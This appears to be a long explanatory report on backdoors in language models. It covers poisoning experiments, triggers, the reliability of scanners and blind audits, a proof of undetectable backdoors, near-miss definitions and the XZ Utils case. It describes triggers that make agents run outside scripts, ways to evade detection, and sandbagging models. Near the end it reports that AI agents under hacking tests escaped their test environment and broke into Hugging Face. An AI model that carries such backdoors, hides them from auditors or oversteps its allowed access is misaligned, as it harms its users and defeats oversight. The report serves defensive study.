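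A false trigger is not an activation in the usual sense, because the trigger is absent. If one harmed a patient, a rule that dates the incident from the harm would still work, but a rule that dates it from the first use of the trigger would not.

Strings that resemble the trigger are a more likely source of accidents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* includes tests of such near-matches. The researchers poisoned a version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests after three trigger words, and about 7% of near-matches also triggered the backdoor. The Pythia model that switched to German was somewhat prone to the same error right after poisoning, but it became precise again during further clean training. If this held more generally, accidental activation would be most likely in versions released soon after insertion, and backdoors in later versions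 would be harder to detect.

Microsoft found that fragments of the real trigger are often enough to activate a backdoor, but these are different from lookalikes. What counts as the trigger also depends on what the model has learned. Hu and colleagues tested file paths that were absent from the poisoned documents but contained the same company name. After supervised fine-tuning, these worked about as well as the paths in the documents (92.0% against 92.2%). The model had learned to respond to a category of paths, so an employee could create a new trigger just by using the company name in a folder name.

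A backdoor that activates does not always succeed. Syros and colleagues measured how often the model issued the planted command and how often the command had its intended effect. The two rates were the same in most configurations, but in one the model issued the command in 41.3% of trials and it worked in 32.7%, so about one in five of the commands it issued failed. In a real deployment, a failed command might be the first sign of the backdoor in the logs, weeks before anyone was hurt.

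### Triggers that may never come

TechRadar reports that the trigger in Papailiopoulos's technique can be a date, a keyword or an error message. In the test with ten edited neurons, an agent assigned to repair a server worked normally for three turns. When the server refused a connection, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. Refused connections are common, so this backdoor might activate within days of deployment, without anyone having chosen the date. If the server never refused a connection, the backdoor would stay dormant.

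A language model has no clock, so a date can trigger a backdoor only if it appears in the model's input, for instance because the surrounding software states the current day at the start of each conversation. Earlier researchers, including Hubinger and colleagues, also tested triggers consisting of text about events after the model's release. An attacker who chose an election or a corporate merger would not know whether the event would happen, or whether the developer would withdraw the model first.

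The software around the model can also keep a backdoor dormant. Syros and colleagues planted theirs with examples from Claude Code, one of several programs that run a model's commands on a computer. In the smaller model, the backdoor's success rate averaged 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in a program called Pi and 37.3% in Codex CLI. An attacker can also tie the backdoor to one program so that it stays dormant in the others. A company could then end a long dormancy by switching to that program, without any change to the model or further action by the attacker.

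The company-name trigger of Hu and colleagues divides users in a similar way. Users at the named company would enter it almost at once in their ordinary work, while a customer elsewhere might use the same model for years without entering it. Dormancy is therefore a property of a particular deployment at least as much as of the model, and the "first activation" of a backdoor in a widely used model is only the earliest of many possible dates.

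Some backdoors can also lose their effect while remaining in the weights. In Hu and colleagues' design, if the attacker stopped maintaining the address that holds the script, the trigger would still produce the planted command, but the command would fetch nothing. Somebody else could later take over the address and make the backdoor dangerous again. In version A of the invented case, therefore, the only technical event that would rule out future harm from the backdoor is the removal of every copy of the model, which the developer cannot achieve when anyone can download the weights.

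### What laboratory dormancy leaves out

None of these experiments measures how long a backdoor stays dormant, because the researchers supply the trigger themselves, usually soon after training, and record how often the backdoor acts. Time alone does not alter a model's weights, so a backdoor that works on the first day should also work a year later if the model and the software around it stay the same. How long it stays dormant depends mainly on how often the trigger turns up in real use, so the 106 days in version B could as easily have been one day or ten years. Laboratory tests don't show how often that happens.

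Poisoned documents also reach the model more easily in the laboratory. Hu and colleagues assume that the documents enter the training data at random positions, and they do not test whether a developer's filters would have stopped them, so their success rates apply only to poison that has already reached the model. They cite Graf and colleagues (2026), who found that such content can get through realistic systems for collecting web text. That finding makes the assumption plausible, but it does not establish what share of a real attacker's pages would get through.

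Researchers also choose behaviours that are easy to measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* uses gibberish partly because it could be detected during pretraining. A real attacker would more likely want something that users overlook, such as a small flaw in generated code or a slightly wrong dose. Hu and colleagues say they do not know whether behaviour that cannot be reduced to a fixed string, such as a security flaw tailored to each program, would be as durable. If it were, the date of first activation would be much harder to recover, because the logs would contain no distinctive command to search for.

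The experiments cannot show how often anyone has tried to plant a backdoor outside a laboratory. A failed attempt leaves poisoned pages on the web but no trace in any model's behaviour. A backdoor that took hold but was never triggered is almost as hard to detect, so a low number of known cases could reflect few attempts or many.

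## Experiments on auditing: what it takes to discover a backdoor

In the invented case, an audit tool flags the model on 4 October and engineers confirm the backdoor on 25 October. Experiments on auditing suggest a longer process, in which any of four events could reasonably count as the discovery.

| Event | What the auditor now has | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A sign that something is unusual | Whether there is a backdoor at all |
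| Reconstructed trigger | An input that may make the backdoor act | Whether it works, and whether it is the attacker's own trigger |
| Reproduced behaviour | Repeated misbehaviour on that input | Whether anybody planted it |
| Traced source | The data or the edit that caused it | Who was responsible, and which other models they reached |

In the invented case, the backdoor counts as discovered once its behaviour has been reproduced. Tracing it to the pages posted on 1 February could take months longer, or fail altogether. The order can also change, because a developer that happens to find poisoned pages in its training data has a likely source before it has a flag.

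### Reconstructing the trigger

Backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than the rest of their training data, and Microsoft's scanner uses this side effect to look for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps.

1. They give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
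2. Software groups the outputs by similarity and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. The scanner puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and scores three effects: whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, whether its output becomes less random, and how unlikely its normal answer becomes. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If quite different questions suddenly get nearly the same answer, the scanner classes the model as backdoored. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the candidate must at least double the share of insecure answers.

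Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted sentence and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and none was larger than 14 billion parameters. When they ran two rival tools on the same models, both did worse than their original papers had claimed. The new scanner's rates might also drop on models that someone else poisoned.

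Because the last step makes the model misbehave, a single run with a positive result flags the model, provides a candidate trigger and reproduces the misbehaviour for the first time. Engineers might then need hours rather than three weeks to confirm the backdoor. But the candidate is not always the attacker's trigger. In one insecure-code model, it did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such a substitute would be enough to confirm the backdoor on 25 October, but searching the logs for it on 8 November could miss the real trigger's use on 15 August, which would make version B look like version A.

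The method depends on the model leaking something recognisable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and reports that only one of 512 freely generated outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, and that this one would not have activated it. The invented case is also outside the scanner's tested range, because Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor entered during supervised fine-tuning, whereas the developer's model picked up the poison from web pages.

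### Reading weights and activations

Some methods look for the backdoor in the weights, without running the suspect model on any text. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 270M, to write code, sometimes with a backdoor that sent the code's web requests to a different address. A script subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and produced a one-page list of the words the change affected most. A language model then read this page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and estimated the chance that the fine-tuned model did anything else relevant to security. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag.

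The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description permitted the new address, it flagged only one of the 47, although the weights were the same. Whether a hidden behaviour is a backdoor therefore depends partly on whether someone asked for it, which is a good reason to require someone responsible for the model to confirm the discovery.

A flag of this kind shows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it, and working out the trigger from the behavior is difficult. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about simple test models, reports that knowing the internal direction associated with the attack's aim did not help to find the trigger.

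*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the model's weights. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with several clean fine-tunes of the same original model. The token that stands out most is the candidate. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger". The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It also wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none after Khilar corrected for differences in the overall size of the weight changes. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to pass the test, as an attacker who knew about it might, the method failed on all eight and the backdoors worked as well as before.

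Both methods need a trustworthy original to compare with. The developer in the invented case has none, because the poison was in the text the model first learned from. Model size is another problem. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a multi-year programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models and degraded badly on large ones, while reconstructing triggers was more powerful but needed much more computing.

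Activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input, provide a different kind of evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple detectors that recognised when test models were about to misbehave. Their reported AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a triggered case received a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such a detector works only when the trigger is present. On the hospital's system, it would have had nothing to detect in version A, but in version B it might have raised a flag on 15 August, seven weeks before the audit tool did.

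### Audits by people and agents who do not know the answer

Tool developers usually know which of their test models have backdoors. Investigators in a blind audit don't, so blind audits give a better idea of how long discovery takes and how often it goes wrong.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up such an audit at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models for another to investigate. Two of the models underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, meant to mislead the investigators. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one model correctly. They had missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified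 two of the five correctly.

The rules of this game contain a usable standard for discovery. To win, the investigators had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each real case and at most 50% to each harmless model, and submit evidence that the referee found reasonably easy to follow. A developer could adopt a similar standard that requires a stated level of confidence and evidence that a second person can check.

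AI agents can repeat such audits more cheaply. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator question each one. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. These rates are generous, since it could submit ten guesses. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. In one case that closely resembled a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through conversation, but with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

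Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often had the evidence but misread it. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the investigators took it for flattery. An auditor who made the same mistake in October and corrected it in December would have had the decisive evidence for two months before discovering the behavior.

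Claims of success can be premature too. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in three models, which *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* identifies as versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. In March, an entrant's write-up, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026), listed all three as solved. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the firm's later results, in which three people fully found the trigger and behaviour of one model and nobody fully identified the other two. A database that dated discoveries by their announcements would therefore have recorded two that had not happened.

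### What a flag is worth

Detection rates look less impressive when applied to a large number of mostly clean models. The comparison should also include *EntropyScan* (2026), which examines models that process both images and text, and the scanner in Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which combines several kinds of evidence into a verdict.

| Test | Backdoored or underperforming models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
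|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed sentence | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 | Not separately counted |
| Bulut, full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 after correction |
| *EntropyScan* | 97.3% of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Tanveer | 4 of 5 labelled "backdoored" | 0 of 17 labelled "backdoored", all 17 "suspicious" |
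| Taylor and colleagues, before further training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

Suppose an organisation scans 1,000 models, five of which have backdoors. Its tool catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, which is slightly better than Bulut's result. On average, the tool flags 4.5 backdoored models (5 × 0.90) and 19.9 clean ones (995 × 0.02), so only 18% of its about 24 flags are correct.

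A flag that unreliable should not count as discovery. If it did, about four in five of the resulting records would concern clean models. The flag's date is still worth recording, because it shows when the developer had a reason to investigate and how long the developer then took to do so.

The same flag is more likely to be correct when there is other evidence of a backdoor. If the developer had already found poisoned pages in its training data and put the chance of a backdoor at 10% before the scan, a flag from this tool would raise it to 83%. That would probably justify withdrawing the model while engineers investigated, although one in six such flags would still be wrong.

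The false-alarm rate matters most in these calculations, and it is often the less certain figure. With no false alarms among 13 clean models, the true rate could still be about 20%, or about 200 false flags in the search of 1,000 models. Bulut's 320 clean models allow a much better estimate. Tanveer's "suspicious" label does not help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, because the scanner gave it to every clean model and to the fifth backdoored one.

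If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first tool's, about four backdoored models and 0.4 clean ones would remain flagged, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. Rerunning the same scan would not achieve this, because most of its errors would recur. Bulut tried an alternative that needs only six example tasks. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on those tasks and lists the words that the fine-tuned model has become more likely to write. With that list, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models.

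Reproducing the behaviour under controlled conditions would settle most flags. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, an entrant in the Jane Street contest accepted a result only if it recurred in reruns and similar control inputs did not produce it. Where possible, the entrant also compared the models with one another or looked at their activations. Engineers in the invented case could apply the same checks to the suspected trigger. If they instead suspected a direct edit to the weights, they could compare the file with a trusted original without needing the trigger.

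Even a trigger that works every time does not prove an attack. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that others can exploit much like planted triggers. On 25 October, the engineers have therefore confirmed only a hidden behaviour, and calling it a backdoor is an inference about where it came from. That inference is easy if the model fetches a script from a stranger's server, which it is unlikely to have learned by accident. If the behaviour is a slightly wrong dose, the engineers might have to wait until its source is traced. They could still keep 25 October as the discovery date and leave the cause open.

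### A proof that some backdoors cannot feasibly be found

Better tools will not necessarily close the gap between insertion and discovery. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

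One version of the proof concerns auditors who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. It uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The backdoored model checks the small details of each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. To find an input on which this model and the original differ, an auditor would have to forge a signature. Such a backdoor can be added to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

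The other version holds even if the auditor has the weights and all the training data. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers. The dishonest trainer draws them from a specially constructed distribution and otherwise follows the normal procedure. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve, so no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing.

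The proof assumes that the cryptographic problems are hard, that the auditor has limited computing time, and that the attacker controls the training. The version that withstands inspection of the weights covers only certain simple networks. Khilar cites later proofs for larger image models, and one for a class of deep networks that holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power, but in all of them the attacker constructs the weights.

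An outsider who posts web pages does not control the training, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a formal reason for part of this. If a model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it in the same way. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The result covers only attacks in which the secret rule enters training through the examples' labels. It concerns reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from noticing that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which the developer in version A does not have before its audit succeeds.

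If incidents are dated by discovery, the proof means that some compromised models may never be given an incident date, however carefully their owners test them. Dating by insertion has the same problem, since nobody can record an insertion date for a backdoor they do not know about. The two rules give different dates if the backdoor is revealed in some way other than testing, such as by a confession or a leaked key. If the loan firm's key leaked five years after training, the insertion rule would date the incident to the year the bank's model was compromised, and the discovery rule would date it to the year of the leak.

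### Does an auditor who fires the trigger activate the backdoor?

Reproducing the behaviour activates the backdoor, and the fourth step of Microsoft's scanner does this automatically when it has a working candidate. Technically, the model does the same thing on the auditor's computer as it would in the hospital. If it can run commands there, the test might delete files or contact the attacker's server, and that contact could alert the attacker to the audit.

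But counting every test as an activation would make the activation date much less useful. Version A's activation would be dated 25 October, or 4 October if the scanner had already fired the trigger, and its dormancy would last 177 or 156 days instead of having no end. Dormancy would then measure how quickly auditors work. Auditors who confirmed a backdoor by reproducing its behaviour could also no longer record that nobody had ever activated it.

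A sensible boundary for activation is whether the backdoor has effects outside the test. Tanveer inspected the models' outputs without executing them. Bulut never ran the generated code and used only web addresses that nobody can register. If such precautions failed and a planted command reached a live system, that would be an activation, even though an auditor caused it. The question doesn't arise with Khilar's method, which doesn't run the suspect model, but an auditor would still have to run the model to confirm the result.

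Testers can also set off a trigger without realising it. Jane Street's warm-up model was supposed to react to the first 15 digits of pi, but often reacted to any mention of "pi". If that happened during a routine quality check and the tester dismissed the odd answer, it would be neither an activation nor a discovery. When the developer searches its logs on 8 November, it has to separate such tests, and the auditors' own, from real use.

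### Is a clean scan evidence that no backdoor exists?

In the worked example, a clean result is fairly good evidence that a model has no backdoor. The tool leaves about 976 models unflagged, of which on average 0.5 have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,000. The calculation holds only if the 90% detection rate applies to the kind of backdoor that might be present.

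A clean audit result often doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. Bulut's weight-reading method caught 85% of backdoors in full fine-tunes but none of 48 in adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model to change its behaviour. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of a web address. A clean result from this method would therefore be almost no evidence against either kind of backdoor. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner may miss some types of backdoor and advises using it alongside other defences. Reese and colleagues warn that even after a developer has found a backdoor and tried to remove it, nobody can be certain that the model is clean.

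A report of a clean scan is therefore useful only if it includes the tool, the model version and the kinds of backdoor the tool can detect. Investigators should not use a clean scan to move the insertion date. Suppose the developer had scanned its model in June with a weaker tool and found nothing. The insertion date would still be 1 May, because the weights did not change between June and October. An investigator who believed the model had no backdoor in June would look for someone who tampered with it over the summer, and might never examine the training data.

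## Case reports: attempts stopped before use and the meaning of near miss

Whether a thwarted poisoning is a near miss depends on what it nearly caused. In version A of the invented case nobody is hurt, so the backdoor may be a near miss for the hospital's patients, but it is not one for the developer, whose model has contained it since 1 May. Definitions of a near miss differ on which of these outcomes matters and on how close the event must come to causing it.

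### Three tests of closeness

The loosest test for a near miss is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of voluntary commitments for developers of the most capable models. Its safety chapter defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a serious incident under the EU's AI Act almost always requires actual harm, so a near miss usually means that harm could have occurred but did not. The definition sets no minimum probability, so read literally it covers poisoned pages that no crawler ever visited, as long as they could have led to a serious incident.

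The word "ultimately" is harder to apply to a dormant backdoor, because nobody can know that the serious incident ultimately did not happen while copies of the model are still running. Version A is therefore not yet a near miss on 25 October. It becomes one only when the developer has withdrawn every copy, which may never happen.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022), defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised the integrity, authenticity, availability or confidentiality of data or services, but that "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise" (quoted from Springlex's online copy, *Article 6 Definitions*). Under this definition, an event that compromises data is not a near miss, even if it hurts nobody. If a model's weights count as stored data, the poisoned training run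 has already compromised them, and version A stops being a near miss on 1 May. A lawyer could object that these weights were never intact and so had no integrity to lose, but that argument would mean nobody could compromise a model by poisoning its training, which is hard to accept.

The AI Incident Database has the strictest test. Atherton and McGregor require a near harm to involve an interrupted chain of events that could readily have caused harm. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. A developer's data filter that removes poisoned pages is a safeguard of this kind, and it acts before any AI system has done anything. In the invented case, a near harm would need something like a model recommending a dangerous dose on 15 August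 and a nurse refusing to give it.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) call a flaw in the system a hazard, a narrower use of the word than the OECD's. Once the flawed system comes into contact with the outside world, the hazard becomes a "situation". A near miss is a later event that could have caused harm. They cover harm that AI systems cause and leave out attacks on the systems themselves, but the sequence suits a backdoor. Version A would be a hazard from 1 May and a situation from its release on 1 June. It would never be a near miss, because no event follows.

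### XZ Utils

The backdoor in XZ Utils, which nobody is known to have used, is a well-documented case from ordinary software. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid volunteer. On several versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ library, and the backdoor exploited this. An attacker with the right key could send a hidden command at the start of a login session and run anything on the machine without logging in.

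The preparation took more than two years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contact to 29 October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, and useful contributions followed. In spring 2022 two other people, whose names were probably invented, complained on the mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to accept a new maintainer. By 30 December 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and on 18 March 2023 Tan published their first release. In June 2023 another contributor with no other trace on the internet supplied a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on.

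| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Tan adds the backdoor's code, hidden in files that look like test data |
| 24 February | Tan publishes version 5.6.0, with a script that builds the backdoor into the finished library |
| 26 February | Debian, a major Linux distribution, adds the version to its "unstable" edition |
| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions start to show memory errors at the point where the backdoor begins |
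| 5 March | The version reaches Debian's "testing" edition |
| 9 March | Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with an altered backdoor that avoids the errors |
| 28 March | Andres Freund finds the backdoor and privately warns Debian and other distributors; Debian reverts to an older version |
| 29 March | Freund warns the public |

Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor while trying to find out why remote logins used more processing power than they should, not while auditing XZ. He found it 33 days after the first malicious release, far sooner than the 177 days in the invented case. The errors of 4 March were a flag 24 days before the discovery, but Tan first published a misleading fix and then removed their real cause. Users of Gentoo, another distribution, had reported crashes as early as 24 February, but those apparently came from a genuine bug in the same release, and the backdoor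 could not work on Gentoo. An investigator looking for the earliest flag could easily mistake those crashes for it.

The attacker was also running out of time. On 29 February a developer proposed a change to systemd, the component that linked the login program to XZ. The change, which systemd's maintainers accepted on 5 March, would have cut the link that the backdoor needed. If Freund had found nothing, the change might have disabled the backdoor on newer systems without anyone knowing it existed.

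### A near miss for some machines and a compromise for others

The malicious versions had mostly reached test editions, including an early version of Fedora 40, but they were also in openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated edition. A few days after the discovery, Corbet (2024) wrote in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* that the code appeared to have been caught before anyone exploited it, though it was too soon to be sure. Undetected, it could have spread to vast numbers of systems. Tan was still pressing Ubuntu to adopt the new version on 28 March, so the chain of events was under way when an outsider interrupted it. The XZ case would meet even Atherton and McGregor's test if it had involved an AI system.

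If someone had installed an affected test edition and left remote login open to the internet, the attacker had a working way into that machine for up to a month, so for that person this was not a near miss. Debian's administrators seem to have viewed their own systems the same way, because on 30 March they stopped building software and reinstalled the machines that build it. CNCF TAG Security's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software supply chains, also treats the case as a compromise, although there is no evidence that anyone used the backdoor.

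Some systems had the malicious version of XZ but were not exposed. CNCF TAG Security lists Arch Linux among the distributions that shipped it, but the login program on Arch does not load the XZ library, so the backdoor could not reach that program. Similarly, software that uses a backdoored model is not exposed if it never supplies the trigger.

XZ was a compromise for the test machines and a near miss for everyone else, and these readings conflict only when one record has to cover both groups. Calling it a near miss would leave out the test machines, while calling it a compromise might suggest that most of the world's servers had been exposed. The better record is a compromise that began on 24 February, with a list of the affected editions and a note that no use is known. For everyone else, the near miss is easier to date from 28 March, because the attack was still in progress until someone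 interrupted it.

Corbet describes two popular reactions to the discovery: that it showed the strength of the free-software community, and that only incredible luck had prevented a disaster. He accepts both, since luck led to the discovery but the community had people able and willing to investigate odd behaviour. The luck deserves more attention when near misses are used to judge defences, because the project's own controls had failed and many other projects relied on the same controls.

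### The 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel

An attempt on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, ended much earlier. In November 2003 someone altered a copy of the kernel's source code kept for developers' convenience. The two added lines looked like an ordinary error check, but they would have let a user take full control of the machine. The developers kept the authoritative version in a different system, and a routine comparison found that the change had no approved counterpart there. They removed it before it could enter a kernel release.

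For Linux users, the 2003 attempt was a near miss in the NIS2 sense, although the intruder did compromise the server that held the copy. It would not count as a near harm under Atherton and McGregor's definition, even if AI had been involved, because a routine check worked as intended. A better defence therefore leads to a less serious classification. That is reasonable here because the attempt was further from harm than XZ, which got past every routine check and into two public releases.

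### Poison aimed at AI models

The closest AI equivalent of the 2003 attempt is a poisoned page that a developer's filter removes before training. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice* agree to gather information about risks, and one suggested method is to review training data for signs of poisoning. A developer has little reason to publish what such a review finds. It may not even know that it has stopped an attack, because a filter can discard an attacker's page as spam, just as it would a careless advertiser's. An attempt stopped this way has no discovery date, and only the attacker knows when the page was posted.

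Poisoned documents can also fail after passing the filter, as they did in the experimental models trained on only 100 of them. A developer that later found such documents in its data could reasonably call them a near miss, but only after testing the model.

Public campaigns are easier to document, but it is hard to tell how far their material has spread. Gomez and colleagues describe the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that seeded AI training data with pro-Kremlin disinformation. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited ten major chatbots and found that they repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time. The false claims reached users, so this was not a near miss, and they needed no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. The audit result does not show that the claims were in the models' weights, because a chatbot that searches the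 web can repeat a page it has just read. In that case, removing the page would solve the problem without retraining.

Some website owners serve generated nonsense to AI crawlers as a protest. They know when they posted it, but they too usually don't know whether a developer collected it, filtered it out or trained on it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a site where developers publish model weights for others to download. An intruder who altered a popular model there could spread a backdoor to many organisations at once. According to the timeline in Fortune (2026), AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026. The agents ran on OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve those tests.

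Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, but it described its own software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) as "verified clean". "Verified clean" implies that somebody checked the packages and images and found no problem. The statement about the models leaves open how many of them anybody examined and what they were compared with.

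Hugging Face did much of the checking itself. It used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, engaged outside forensic specialists, and published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. Dubach's summary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says the company found no unauthorised commit (a recorded change to stored files), no altered package that had shipped, and no database write from the machines it examined. Dubach calls these findings bounded, because finding no altered package does not show that the agents were unable to alter one.

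Outside researchers also investigated. For Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They studied why the attacking agents acted as they did, so their work provides little evidence about the files on Hugging Face. The models' publishers are better placed to check those files, if they kept original copies for comparison.

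The break-in was a completed compromise of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials. Calling it a near miss for the hosted models would imply that tampering came close, but the published findings do not indicate that the agents tried it. A more accurate record would list the intrusion as an incident and state what the company checked and that it found no tampering. If somebody later found a backdoor in a model hosted there, it could have been inserted between 9 and 13 July, and the company's statement of 16 July would not rule that out.

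### Where near miss stops being the right word

The attempts in these cases were stopped at different stages, and the definitions classify most of those stages differently. The table applies to a backdoor that could cause a serious incident.

| How far the attempt got | *Code of Practice* | NIS2 | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted but not collected | Near miss, read literally | Near miss, read literally | Not a near harm |
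| Collected but filtered out | Near miss | Near miss | Not a near harm |
| Trained on, but no backdoor formed | Near miss | Near miss | Not a near harm |
| Backdoor in the weights, model not released | Near miss once the developer deletes the model | Compromise | Not a near harm |
| Released, but nobody used the trigger | Near miss once every copy is gone | Compromise | Not a near harm |
| Trigger used, but an outsider prevented the harm | Near miss | Compromise | Near harm |

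For the model, insertion is the most sensible point at which to stop calling the event a near miss. Before insertion, the developer can end the matter by deleting some pages. Afterwards it has to find the backdoor, withdraw the model and warn its customers, and until it does so the outcome depends on whether the trigger appears. "Near miss" could also lead the hospital in version A to think that the danger has passed. "Compromise with no known harm" describes the situation on 25 October more accurately.

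A near miss for the patients remains possible until somebody is hurt, but it should involve an event that could have hurt them, and months in which nobody entered the trigger are not such an event. An insider who alters a developer's stored training data has already compromised the data, even if a colleague notices before training starts and the model is unaffected.

### Which attempts are worth counting

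Near misses are useful because they far outnumber injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. By contrast, among 100 incidents that the AI Incident Database shows as coded for whether they caused harm, 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. The two sources use different definitions, but the contrast suggests that most AI near misses never reach a public database.

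The Hugging Face break-in had warning signs of this kind. OpenAI's report lists two earlier events involving Artifactory, an internal store for software packages. In May, agents used it in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. The agents later got out of their test environment through another flaw in the same software. Reporting the May event at the time might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have given other developers two months' notice of a behaviour to look for in their own tests.

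If every poisoned page counted as an attempt, though, the reports would be useless. A single attacker using as many poisoned documents as Hu and colleagues did could generate about half a million near misses. The totals would also be misleading, because a developer that improved its filter would catch more pages and appear to be under heavier attack. Atherton and McGregor face a similar problem with online campaigns, and tell editors not to create a record for every post or target. For poisoning, the natural unit to count is the campaign, if the developer can tell that the pages belong together.

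Gomez and colleagues offer a more selective test, which asks whether a closely averted incident has revealed a way of failing that affects other systems or countries. An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, was one event that passed. Security researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens there in under three minutes. XZ would pass too, because many projects depend on a single overworked maintainer. A spam page that an ordinary filter removed would not pass. Poisoned text that got through a widely used filter would pass even if the model trained on it never acquired a backdoor, since other developers may rely on the same filter.

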